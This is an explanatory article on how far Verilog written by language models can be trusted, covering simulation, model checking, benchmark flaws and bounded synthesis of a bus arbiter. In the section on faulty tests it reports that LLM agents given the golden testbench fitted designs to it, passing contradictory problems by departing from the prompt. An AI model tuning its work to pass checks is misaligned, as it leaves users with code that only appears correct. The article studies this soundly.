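# Correctness guarantees for hardware code written by language models

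## Hardware description code and what makes it correct

Engineers use hardware description languages to write digital circuits as text, much as programmers write software. The most popular one is Verilog, which dates from 1984 and is now part of a larger standard called SystemVerilog. A Verilog file can hold the design of a chip or the configuration of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections its owner can change after purchase. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write Verilog too, usually from a description in plain English. Their code often works, but whether anyone can be sure of that depends on what the code describes and on what "correct" means for a circuit.

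### What Verilog describes

A digital circuit has wires that carry a 0 or a 1, gates that compute simple functions such as "and" and "not", and registers that store values. A clock signal flips between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. Each time it rises, the registers take in new values and hold them until the next rise, one clock cycle later. Verilog's unit of design is the module. The module below has two registers, `a` and `b`, and its output goes to 1 for one cycle whenever the input `d` has changed from 0 to 1.

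```verilog
module rise_detect (input clk, input d, output rise);
  reg a, b;
  assign rise = a & ~b;
  always @(posedge clk) a <= d;
  always @(posedge clk) b <= a;
endmodule
```

The `assign` line describes gates whose output, `rise`, is 1 when `a` is 1 and `b` is 0. Each `always` line describes a register that changes at the rising edge of the clock (`posedge clk`). Register `a` copies the input and `b` copies `a`, so `b` lags `a` by one cycle. Code that specifies what each register holds after every clock cycle is called register-transfer level (RTL) code.

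Those lines describe three concurrent processes, not steps that run from top to bottom as in software. Each process runs when something it depends on changes, and the language doesn't specify which of the two `always` processes goes first. With `<=`, the order doesn't matter, because each change is delayed until the other processes have read the old value. With a plain `=` in both lines, the module would work if the second process ran first. If the first one did, `b` would copy the new value of `a`, the two registers would always hold the same value, and `rise` would stay at 0.

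*The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (Lööw, 2025) showed that the official 1,354-page standard allows so many more orderings of concurrent processes than working designers assume that almost all non-trivial Verilog would break under a literal reading. The standard's pseudocode and prose also disagree about what `<=` does. Lööw repaired an earlier mathematical model of the language and could then run nearly all of that model's test designs correctly. These problems affect proofs because a proof about Verilog code is always about some mathematical model of the language, and that model has to match what the tools and the silicon do.

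### From code to silicon

Logic synthesis software translates RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Physical design then places every gate on the chip and routes the wires, and a factory makes the chip from the resulting layout using photomasks, which act as stencils for the chip's layers. Synthesis software can translate only part of Verilog into gates. Engineers use the rest of the language for testbenches, programs that feed chosen inputs to a simulated circuit and compare its outputs with expected ones.

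Software companies ship fixes every week, but a chip's owner can't install a fix for a wrong gate. The maker can correct the design, but this requires some new masks, though not a full set, and another pass through the factory, which takes a few months. In mid-2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the price of a full set of masks above $10 million for 7-nanometre chips and near $40 million for the 3-nanometre generation. Intel's server chip Ice Lake went through six revisions before it shipped.

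Most chip projects need more than one manufacturing pass. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was about 24% in 2022, but Siemens changed how it recruits participants after that survey, so the longer trend is less certain than the recent drop. Siemens also sells verification tools, which gives it an interest in the subject. Errors of logic and function remain a major cause of revisions, but Siemens warns against attributing the numbers to a single cause, since firmware, power, safety and security problems also force revisions.

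The best-known error of this kind was in Intel's Pentium processor of 1993. Its division circuit looked up each digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. About one in 9 billion values triggered the fault. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it while computing reciprocals of prime numbers, and Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million. Intel blamed a faulty script for the five wrong entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table by examining the transistors under a microscope, instead attributes them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. On this account, the definition left out 16 entries, 11 of which did no harm, and the circuit implemented it correctly.

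### Correct with respect to what

A circuit has one run for each infinite sequence of inputs. A specification defines which runs are acceptable, and the circuit is functionally correct if all its runs are acceptable. The same circuit can therefore be correct under one specification and incorrect under another, and correctness has no meaning without a specification. Functional correctness does not cover speed, power use or chip area.

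Specifications come in several forms. A set of tests is the weakest, since it fixes the expected outputs for a finite list of inputs and leaves everything else open. A reference model is a trusted design or program whose behaviour the new circuit must match. It settles every input, and whatever mistakes it contains become part of the specification. Engineers also write assertions beside the code, single properties that a tool can check, most often in the assertion language built into SystemVerilog:

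```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(g1 && g2));
```

This line requires that `g1` and `g2` are never both 1 at a clock edge. A few assertions rarely describe everything a circuit should do.

Temporal logic can go further, because it describes whole endless runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes ordinary logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies") and adds operators about time. If φ and ψ are formulas, then at a given cycle of a run:

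- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one cycle later.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later cycle, and φ holds at every cycle before that.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later cycle.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later cycle.

The last two operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means there is no cycle at which φ fails.

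### An arbiter for two clients

Suppose two parts of a chip share a bus, a set of wires that only one of them may use at a time. Client 1 raises a request signal r1 when it needs the bus, and client 2 raises r2. A circuit called an arbiter answers with the grant signals g1 and g2. It must never grant both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, write this in LTL as three properties that must all hold:

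```
G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)        never both grants at once
G (r1 → F g1)       every request by client 1 gets a grant
G (r2 → F g2)       every request by client 2 gets a grant
```

*A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format* (Jacobs and Klein, 2016) defines TLSF, a file format in which the number of clients is a parameter, so one short specification covers arbiters of any size.

These three properties leave a good deal open, even though they look like a complete description. They allow a grant that no client requested. One arbiter that Finkbeiner and Klein discuss satisfies all three properties by granting the bus to one client all the time and switching over when the other requests it. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) uses the same example to illustrate that a circuit can meet its specification and still surprise the person who wrote the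 specification.

Here is a tempting implementation, the fixed-priority arbiter:

```verilog
module arbiter (input r1, input r2, output g1, output g2);
  assign g1 = r1;
  assign g2 = r2 & ~r1;
endmodule
```

Client 1 gets the bus whenever it requests it, and client 2 gets it when client 1 is quiet. The two grants can never coincide, since g2 requires r1 to be 0 and g1 requires it to be 1. Every request by client 1 gets its grant in the same cycle. The third property fails. If both clients request in every cycle, g1 is always 1, g2 is always 0, and client 2 waits forever, which engineers call starvation. (As written, the formula also rules out a less dramatic run, in which client 2 requests once, at the same moment as client 1, and then gives up. A designer who knows that clients hold their requests until they get a grant can add that as an assumption. The starvation run remains.)

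### Three ways to check a circuit

**Simulation** runs the circuit as a program on an ordinary computer, with a testbench supplying the inputs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant method in industry. Engineers write some inputs by hand, generate others at random within limits, and measure how much of the design the tests have exercised, but no such measure can show that the tests are sufficient. Even a circuit that only adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and a simulator testing a million pairs per second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Most work on LLM-written Verilog still relies on simulation as evidence of correctness, although simulation cannot provide a formal guarantee, as *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) points out.

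**Model checking** covers every possible run of a circuit. The checker converts the negation of the specification into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification. It then combines this automaton with the circuit and searches for a run that both allow. If there is none, the circuit meets the specification. If there is one, the checker returns it as a counterexample. The main obstacle is size, since a circuit with n one-bit registers can have up to 2^n states, and real designs have many thousands of registers. Modern checkers avoid listing every state, but they can still run out of time or memory and return no answer.

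**Equivalence checking** compares two designs. It either proves, typically with a logic solver, that they give the same outputs for all inputs, or returns an input on which they differ. Chip companies use it to confirm that the netlist from logic synthesis behaves the same as the RTL. For the arbiter, a checker would confirm that `r2 & ~r1` and `~(r1 | ~r2)` are the same function, where `|` means "or". Both versions are equally unfair to client 2, and the check would not detect this.

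### Why simulation cannot refute "eventually"

The fixed-priority arbiter has no registers and only four combinations of inputs, so a testbench can try them all in four cycles. Each output will look reasonable, including the one where both clients request and client 1 wins. If the testbench then holds both requests at 1 for a million cycles, client 2 gets no grant, but the log still contains no violation because the property sets no deadline. Client 1 might drop its request in the next cycle, and client 2 would then get its grant.

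*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of these two kinds of property. A safety property forbids some bad event, and any run that violates it reaches a definite point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Mutual exclusion is a safety property because a single cycle with both grants at 1 violates it, whatever happens later. A liveness property requires some good event, and any finite beginning of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies it. The arbiter's two response properties are liveness properties, so a finite log alone can never refute them.

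A model checker gets around this because it works on the circuit itself, which has finitely many states. An endless run must return to a state it has already visited, and from there it can repeat the same loop forever. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) describes the resulting counterexamples as lasso-shaped, meaning that a finite stretch leads into a loop and the awaited event occurs in neither. The fixed-priority arbiter is in the same state in every cycle, so its lasso is a single cycle with r1 = r2 = 1, g1 = 1 and g2 = 0, repeated forever, which proves that client 2 can starve.

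Biere and colleagues also showed how to find such loops with a tool that handles only safety. They add storage to the circuit that can save a copy of the state at any moment, and a flag that records whether the awaited event has happened. The tool can then check for a return to the saved state with the flag still unset, as it would for any other bad event. Another option is to change the specification. If client 2 must get its grant within 16 cycles, the requirement becomes a safety property and a simulation can refute it, but somebody has to choose the limit, and one that is too low rejects good arbiters.

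### Where a guarantee can come from

An LLM produces code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the module is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a different circuit on each attempt. Always taking the most probable token makes the output repeatable but not necessarily correct. Training makes working code more probable, and recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which helps a great deal. Still, no step checks the circuit's runs against a specification. If the model leaves out `& ~r1` in the arbiter, the result is valid Verilog that grants the bus to both clients at once.

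A guarantee that a circuit is correct can come from its generator or from a checker. If a generator's method ensures that every circuit it produces satisfies the specification, those circuits are correct by construction. An LLM alone does not ensure this. A checker examines one finished circuit, and its verdict holds no matter who or what wrote the code. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) states that the LLM's Verilog "is not correct by construction" and passes each module to a model checker, which either proves it correct or produces a counterexample that the LLM uses to repair it. Each new circuit needs its own proof, however, and the checker may fail to find one.

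The two can also combine. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, 2026), an LLM proposes each design decision, and a separate program carries out the step only after proving it sound. The LLM remains unreliable, but the system around it acts as a generator with a guarantee. Every arrangement still has a trusted base, meaning the parts that people have to take on trust: the specification, the checker or generator program, any translation between languages, and the interpretation of Verilog that the proof depends on.

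Several of the generators go by the name "synthesis", which has three established meanings in hardware design:

| Term | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | A temporal-logic specification | A circuit that satisfies it, or a proof that none exists |
| High-level synthesis (HLS) | A C or C++ program | RTL |
| Logic synthesis | RTL | Gates |

Only reactive synthesis has to work out how the circuit should behave. Given the three arbiter formulas, a sound tool searches for a design that satisfies them, so it cannot return the fixed-priority arbiter. The other two start from behaviour that somebody has already written down. If a logic synthesis tool is given the fixed-priority arbiter and works correctly, it will produce gates that starve client 2.

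## Checking generated Verilog by simulation

Most published scores for LLM-written Verilog come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of design problems marked automatically, usually by simulation. According to *Insights from Verification* (2025), the two benchmarks researchers use most are VerilogEval and RTLLM, both from 2023. The best models now solve nearly all the problems in both. How well these scores measure the correctness of the circuits depends on how many wrong designs pass the tests and whether the tests themselves are correct.

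### How a benchmark marks an answer

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. Each exercise is to write one module that doesn't use other modules. The exercises range in difficulty from circuits with a few gates to finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of states. Many of the original exercises rely on drawings, so the team rewrote them by hand as text.

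One easy problem asks for a circuit that reverses the order of eight bits. The LLM gets this request in English, together with the first line of the module, and has to write the rest. A correct result looks like this:

```verilog
module top_module (input [7:0] in, output [7:0] out);
  assign out = {in[0], in[1], in[2], in[3],
                in[4], in[5], in[6], in[7]};
endmodule
```

The given first line fixes the name and width of every signal, so a ready-made testbench can connect to whatever the LLM writes. A script compiles the answer with Icarus Verilog, a free simulator, and runs it alongside a reference solution on the same inputs. Some inputs are patterns chosen by a person, and the rest are random. The random inputs last a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems and several thousand for complex ones. The testbench compares the two sets of outputs at clock edges or, if the circuit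 has no registers, whenever an input changes, and the answer fails if there is a single mismatch. Researchers call a benchmark's official testbench its golden testbench.

*RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects 30 common designs, 11 of them arithmetic circuits such as adders and dividers. The largest is a simplified processor of 518 lines. The current version has 50 designs. Each design comes with a description, a testbench and a reference design by a human engineer. RTLLM's testbenches contain the expected outputs directly, while VerilogEval's get them by running the reference design. Lu and colleagues warn that their testbenches sample only a reasonable number of cases, so a design can pass all of them and still be wrong.

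### What pass@k measures

An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The usual measure is pass@k, the expected share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, testers draw n samples for each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. They then average over all problems:

```
pass@k = average of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]
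```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures. If 6 of 20 samples pass on a problem, the formula gives 1 − 14/20, or 30%, for k = 1 and 1 − 2,002/15,504, or 87%, for k = 5.

Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who uses the first answer they get. Pass@5 is higher, but it only helps people who can tell which of the five answers is good, and nobody has a golden testbench for a new circuit. Also, "pass" means only that the testbench found no mismatch.

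Scores have risen quickly. In *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B scored highest of fourteen models, with a pass@1 of 57.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 75.4% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on VerilogEval's second version and 65.4% on RTLLM. In 2026 Li tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a single call per problem, and it solved 147 of the 152 VerilogEval problems that have no known defects and 39 of 42 in RTLLM.

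### Why wrong designs pass

One of RTLLM's designs is a 32-bit adder, which has too many input pairs for any testbench to try them all. Suppose an adder works except when a carry starts at the lowest bit and travels through all 32 positions. Only one input pair in 8.6 billion triggers this error, so a thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it. An engineer who knows adders would catch it with one test, by adding 1 to a number whose bits are all 1. Hand-picked patterns are worth including for this reason, but they only cover mistakes that somebody thought of.

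To measure how often this matters, Jin and colleagues ran RTLLM's own testbenches on code that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the benchmark, then checked the code for equivalence with the reference designs. They used Yosys, a free synthesis tool, to translate both versions into netlists, and JasperGold, a commercial formal verification tool, to compare them.

| Result | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 17.9% |
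| Fails the testbench | 30.8% |
| Passes the testbench, fails the equivalence check | 22.7% |
| Passes both | 28.6% |

Of the samples, 51.3% passed the testbenches, but 44.2% of those failed the formal check. The 44.2% figure comes from one model, now old, on 50 fairly small designs, though later papers, including Li's, quote it as if it applied to LLM-written designs in general.

The equivalence check may also overstate the number of real bugs, because it covers inputs that the description never mentions. A divider could fail just because it returns an unusual value for division by zero. Jin and colleagues don't break down the differences they found, so it's unclear how many an engineer would call errors.

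Some testbenches miss bugs because they don't exercise the whole design. Line coverage, the share of the reference's lines that run during simulation, averages 96.0% in RTLLM, but the worst testbench that Jin and colleagues found in existing benchmarks reached only 59.1%. A testbench with full line coverage can still miss bugs. If an LLM leaves `& ~r1` out of the fixed-priority arbiter, the faulty line will still produce correct outputs in any testbench that never raises both requests at once.

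Jin and colleagues wrote testbenches with 100% line coverage for their benchmark, RealBench, but some wrong designs still passed. GPT-4-Turbo's pass@1 on single modules was 9.4% by testbench and 4.4% by formal check, so more than half of the designs that passed the testbenches failed the formal check. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (10.9% and 8.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (8.0% and 7.8%).

### How much a pass is worth

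Let p be the share of an LLM's samples that are correct, and f the share of wrong samples that the testbench accepts. If it accepts all the correct ones too, then the chance that an accepted design is correct is

```
p / (p + (1−p)·f)
```

With p = 0.3, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 28.6%, the 44.2% figure implies that f is about 0.34. The exact shares in the table give 0.32. Both estimates count samples with syntax errors as wrong, and no testbench can accept those. Among the wrong designs that compiled, 42% passed.

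The value of a pass depends heavily on p. With f at 0.34:

| Share of samples that are correct (p) | Chance that an accepted design is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 13% |

A testbench that is good enough for easy modules written by a strong LLM can provide almost no evidence of correctness for a design that the LLM rarely gets right. People need that evidence most for hard designs.

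Sampling until a design passes doesn't make the accepted design more likely to be correct. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p = 0.3 and an incorrect sample passes with probability f = 0.34. One sample then passes 54% of the time, and at least one of five independent samples passes 98% of the time, but in both cases an accepted design has a 56% chance of being correct.

The table holds f constant, but f depends on the LLM's mistakes as well as on the testbench. On the same RealBench tests, wrong designs that passed made up 5.0% of GPT-4-Turbo's samples and 0.2% of DeepSeek-R1's. Jin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 often made crude errors on these tasks, such as inventing module headers, and any test catches those. So f need not fall as models improve.

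 A model whose few remaining errors are all subtle could have a higher f than either of these.

### When the tests are wrong

Golden testbenches can also fail correct designs. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis et al., 2025) combined VerilogEval, RTLLM and two other benchmarks into one evaluation. It corrected the reference designs of six VerilogEval problems and four RTLLM problems, and dropped two more RTLLM problems. Some of these references didn't work properly, and synthesis tools couldn't turn others into gates.

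Li's 2026 audit covered both benchmarks and the self-contained problems of a newer one, which Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChipBench*, built to be harder. It found 26 problems, out of 236, with defects that affect the verdict:

- Nine are contradictory. The prompt asks for one behaviour and the testbench expects another, so a design can pass only by departing from the prompt.
- Nine have unreliable testbenches. Some reject even the reference design. In others the verdict depends on the order in which the simulator happens to run concurrent processes.
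- Eight are ambiguous. The prompt leaves something open or describes it inconsistently, and the testbench accepts only one reading.

Li then ran several methods on all 236 problems. The simplest was a single call to an LLM. MAGE is a group of LLM agents that write their own testbench and use it to debug the design. ACE-RTL passes a design back and forth between a generator, a reflector that studies the failures, and a coordinator. By default, both systems also get feedback from the golden testbench that later determines their score. Li tested MAGE with and without this feedback. In each cell below, the first number is for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the second for Gemini 4 Argon.

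| Method | Sound (210) | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 198 / 200 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| MAGE, golden testbench hidden | 203 / 202 | 0 / 1 | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| MAGE, with access | 209 / 210 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 6 / 7 |
| ACE-RTL, with access | 209 / 210 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 |

With the stronger model, access to the testbench raises MAGE's passes on the sound problems from 202 to all 210. Results on the contradictory problems suggest that this gain could come from fitting designs to the testbench rather than from better engineering. On those problems, access raises MAGE's passes from one to eight, and all eight designs do something other than what the prompt requested. The feedback pushes a design towards whatever the testbench accepts, which usually improves the design when the testbench and the prompt agree. The score doesn't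 show whether a given fix made the circuit correct or only made it pass the tested cases.

Feedback also changes the calculation about accepted designs. An agent that edits its code until the mismatches disappear removes the errors that the testbench can detect but has no reason to fix the others. Any errors left in an accepted design are therefore ones that this testbench will never reveal, a bias that independent sampling does not have.

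The agents weren't necessarily wrong to follow the testbench over the prompt. An engineer who found a conflict between the two might do the same, although a good one would report it. Comparing MAGE with a single call is more realistic when the golden testbench is hidden from MAGE, since a new design doesn't come with an official testbench. In that comparison, MAGE's own tests and debugging helped it pass five more sound problems than a single call with the weaker model, and two more with the stronger one. When Li's own stepwise refinement framework had no access to the golden testbench, it passed none of the contradictory problems.

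The same pressure can act during training. *Insights from Verification* describes an LLM trained by reinforcement learning with testbench feedback, which rewards it for passing the tests. A gap in those tests can affect any design the LLM writes later, including designs that are never tested.

### Problems the models may have seen before

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's training data, is another reason to distrust high scores. HDLBits is a public website, and VerilogEval's problems and reference solutions are in a public repository. An LLM that has memorised a solution will pass that problem, but the pass is weak evidence that it could solve a new one. Li attributes part of the single call's strong performance to contamination.

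Gemini 4 Argon passed one of the nine contradictory problems in a single call, without access to the testbench, even though a design that follows the prompt must fail. This is a slight hint that the model may have memorized the reference solution, but it could also have misread the prompt in a way that happened to pass, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

Jin and colleagues suggest that people who train their own models remove every training example that scores above 0.5 against the benchmark's text on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text overlap. Users of commercial models can't do this because they don't control the training data.

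### Larger designs

ChipBench's 44 modules average 62 lines, compared with 16 for VerilogEval's reference modules, and some come from open-source processors. Yu and colleagues check each answer with hand-written cases and more than 1,000 random inputs. In their January 2026 tests, Claude 4.5 Opus had a pass@1 of 30.74%. MAGE reached 37.41%, although it scored over 95% on VerilogEval. No model solved more than two of the nine processor modules, even with ten attempts. For modules that contain other modules, the prompt supplied the inner ones because every model had failed to write the whole hierarchy.

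The audit weakens this evidence that success on small modules doesn't carry over. Fourteen of the 26 defective problems are among ChipBench's 30 self-contained ones, so an LLM that followed every prompt perfectly could count on passing only 16. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 11 of the 30. Both Gemini models passed 14 of the 16 sound problems with a single call. They are newer than the models Yu and colleagues tested, so the improvement has at least two causes, newer models and the exclusion of defective problems, and the published numbers don't separate them. The audit didn't cover the nine processor modules. Scores on these barely differ between models (the small Llama 3.1 8B solved one), which could mean that the problems are very hard or that more of the tests are faulty.

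RealBench is a bigger step up in difficulty. It uses four open-source designs: an encoder and a decoder for the AES encryption standard, a controller for SD memory cards, and a processor. The specifications for its 60 module tasks average about 10,000 tokens, according to *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026). Four more tasks require an entire design, averaging more than 3,500 lines. In 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best result on the module tasks, at 13.3%, and no model produced a working system. Among modules without submodules, o1-preview got half of the circuits that had registers but no state machine right, and none of those with a state machine.

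The score of zero on whole systems is out of date. *HINT* (2026), which has the LLM work through an executable description of the hardware's intent, produced an AES design and an SD-card controller that pass RealBench's own tests. This evidence still comes from simulation, however, so these much larger designs may also be wrong despite passing. *HINT* leaves out the processor because the testbench released for it applies only short sequences of input signals and never runs a real program, so a pass would have been weak evidence of correctness.

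*GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. It tested nine models on ten designs, including a serial-port controller and a small processor, from OpenCores, a public library of circuits. An answer had to have the right inputs and outputs, compile, fit together with all its submodules, and contain no unfinished parts. It then had to pass an equivalence check against the original design. Each model had three attempts and received a short message about the earliest failure after each one.

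Claude completed seven of the ten designs, DeepSeek three, and GPT-5 and Gemini two each. Five smaller models specialised in Verilog completed three between them. No model completed the SHA-256 hash function or a fast multiplier based on the Toom-Cook method. Each model had only one run per design. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models would probably do better. The original designs are public, and Susan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them.

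Of the 73 designs that failed, only four failed at the equivalence check. The others had the wrong ports, didn't compile, or lacked whole parts, all of which an engineer would notice quickly. Of the 21 designs that reached the check, 17 passed. Some of these were still wasteful. Claude's version of a PID controller, a circuit that keeps a machine at a set point, needed almost six times as many gates and registers as the original.

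An equivalence check needs a trusted design to compare against, and Susan and colleagues had one only because each of their ten circuits already existed. For a new circuit, the proof has to start from a specification instead.

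## Bounded synthesis of an arbiter from its specification

Reactive synthesis starts from the specification alone. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and the first general solutions date from the 1960s. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for specifications in LTL. The worst-case running time of any general method therefore grows roughly like 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the specification. This is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

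The worst case comes from short formulas that only enormous circuits can satisfy. *Bounded Synthesis* (Schewe and Finkbeiner, 2007) questions whether a tool should consider such circuits, since they would probably break other limits of the design, such as the available memory. Its method sets a bound on the number of states, searches for a circuit within that bound, and raises the bound if there is none. The effort then depends on the size of the smallest circuit that works, which is typically far below the theoretical maximum. *BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2018) describes the best-known implementation, a tool of the same name that won the LTL synthesis track of the 2016 SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for these tools.

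### An automaton that looks for violations

The method first translates the specification into an automaton that reads a run of the circuit, inputs and outputs together, one cycle at a time. For the two-client arbiter, four states are enough:

| From | To | Condition in this cycle |
|---|---|---|
| watch | watch | always |
| watch | clash | g1 = 1 and g2 = 1 |
| watch | wait1 | r1 = 1 and g1 = 0 |
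| watch | wait2 | r2 = 1 and g2 = 0 |
| wait1 | wait1 | g1 = 0 |
| wait2 | wait2 | g2 = 0 |
| clash | clash | always |

When several rows apply in the same cycle, the automaton follows all of them, as if it had split into copies. A copy with no applicable row disappears. Suppose client 1 requests the bus in cycle 5 and gets it in cycle 9. One copy stays in watch, ready for the next request. Another moves to wait1, remains there for four cycles, and disappears when g1 rises.

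The states wait1, wait2 and clash are called rejecting. A run satisfies the specification if every copy visits rejecting states only finitely often. A copy whose grant never comes breaks this rule by staying in wait1 or wait2 forever, and so does a copy that enters clash, which has no way out, so the rule covers both liveness and safety. Such an automaton is called a universal co-Büchi automaton, "universal" because every copy must meet the condition and "co-Büchi" because the condition is that rejecting states are visited only finitely often.

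Bounded synthesis tools derive a universal co-Büchi automaton from the automaton that model checkers use to detect violations of a specification. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Bounded synthesis skips the second exponential step of classical synthesis, which converts the automaton into a deterministic one that never splits into several runs.

### The constraints

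A circuit with n states can be written as a table that lists the outputs and the next state for each state and each combination of inputs. Bounded synthesis treats every entry as an unknown and sets constraints that hold only if the circuit is correct.

The difficulty is to express "finitely often" in a finite set of constraints. Schewe and Finkbeiner do it with a counter. Imagine the circuit and the automaton running side by side, so that at each moment the circuit is in some state s and a copy of the automaton is in some state q. Each pair (s, q) gets either a blank, for pairs that never occur, or a whole number. Two rules apply:

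- The pair of starting states has a number.
- If (s, q) has a number and some input leads from it to (s′, q′) in one cycle, then (s′, q′) has a number that is at least as large, and strictly larger if q′ is rejecting.

If a copy could visit rejecting states infinitely often, it would return to some rejecting pair, because there are only finitely many pairs. By the second rule, that pair's number would then have to be larger than itself, which is impossible, so a valid numbering rules out every violation. Every correct circuit also has a valid numbering, in which each pair's number is the largest number of rejecting visits on any path that leads to it. This number is at most n times the number of rejecting states, so a few bits are enough to store it.

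Each constraint concerns a single clock cycle, and together they form one large formula of ordinary logic. For the arbiter with n = 2, the formula has 64 yes-or-no unknowns: 16 for the next states, 16 for the outputs, 8 for whether each pair has a number, and 24 for the bits of those numbers. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that make such a formula true or proves that there are none. Finkbeiner and Klein state the central theorem that the formula has a solution if and only if some machine with n states satisfies the specification.

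The solver finds the circuit and a proof of its correctness at the same time. *Synthesis of coordination programs from linear temporal logic* (2019), which uses BoSy as its back end, describes the numbered pairs as an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. The counter is a rank function, the standard way to prove that something must eventually happen.

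### One state fails and two succeed

With n = 1, the table has one row for each of the four input combinations, and each row can contain any of four outputs. That gives 256 possible circuits, including the fixed-priority arbiter. All 256 fail because of the row for r1 = r2 = 1. If both clients request in every cycle, a circuit with one state gives the same output every time. Granting both clients violates mutual exclusion, granting only one starves the other, and granting neither starves both.

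The solver reaches the same conclusion through the counter. If the row grants the bus to client 1, an automaton copy can move from watch to wait2 and stay there while the circuit remains in its only state. The pair of wait2 and that circuit state is rejecting and leads to itself, so its number would have to be greater than itself.

There is a solution with two states (n = 2), A and B. The last four columns give the numbers for the pairs, and a dash marks a blank.

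| State | Outputs | Next state | watch | wait1 | wait2 | clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | g1 = 1, g2 = 0 | B | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| B | g1 = 0, g2 = 1 | A | 0 | – | 1 | – |

A request by client 2 in state A sends a copy to wait2 and raises the counter from 0 to 1. The circuit is now in state B, where g2 is 1, so the copy disappears. Client 1's requests work the same way in state B. In Verilog, one register holds the state:

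```verilog
module arbiter (input clk, input r1, input r2, output g1, output g2);
  reg s = 0;
  assign g1 = ~s;
  assign g2 = s;
  always @(posedge clk) s <= ~s;
endmodule
```

This circuit is provably correct, but it never reads r1 or r2. It alternates the grants whether or not the bus is requested. Finkbeiner and Klein find the same solution and concede that it may not be the best choice for a real application. However, it is the smallest solution, and the three formulas allow it.

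The argument that one state is not enough extends to larger arbiters. If k clients all request in every cycle, the circuit must produce k different outputs for the same input, so it needs at least k states. The tool must fail k − 1 times before it succeeds, and the constraints grow with each attempt. The plain SAT encoding also has separate unknowns for every combination of input values, and each additional input signal doubles the number of combinations.

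In *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis*, Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2018) reduced the second problem by using quantified Boolean formulas, which can directly express "for every input there is an output". With a limit of one hour per problem, this encoding handled the simple arbiter for up to eight clients, in 2.7 seconds in total. The SAT encoding handled up to seven, in about 1,000 seconds. Neither encoding did well on harder specifications. For a stricter arbiter, the SAT encoding reached four clients and the quantified encoding reached three.

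### When no circuit exists

An engineer who sees the alternating arbiter might add the obvious missing requirement, that a client gets a grant only while it requests one:

```
G (g1 → r1)
G (g2 → r2)
```

No circuit satisfies all five formulas. Suppose both clients request in the first cycle and never again. The circuit can grant at most one of them in that cycle. The other must get its grant later, but the new formulas forbid this because its request is gone.

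A specification is realizable if some circuit satisfies it for every possible sequence of inputs. Researchers call the source of the inputs the environment and treat it as the circuit's opponent. A strategy for the environment determines the next inputs, which can depend on the circuit's earlier outputs. If some strategy forces every circuit to violate the specification, that strategy proves the specification is unrealizable. Here the strategy is a fixed sequence in which two requests arrive simultaneously and no more follow.

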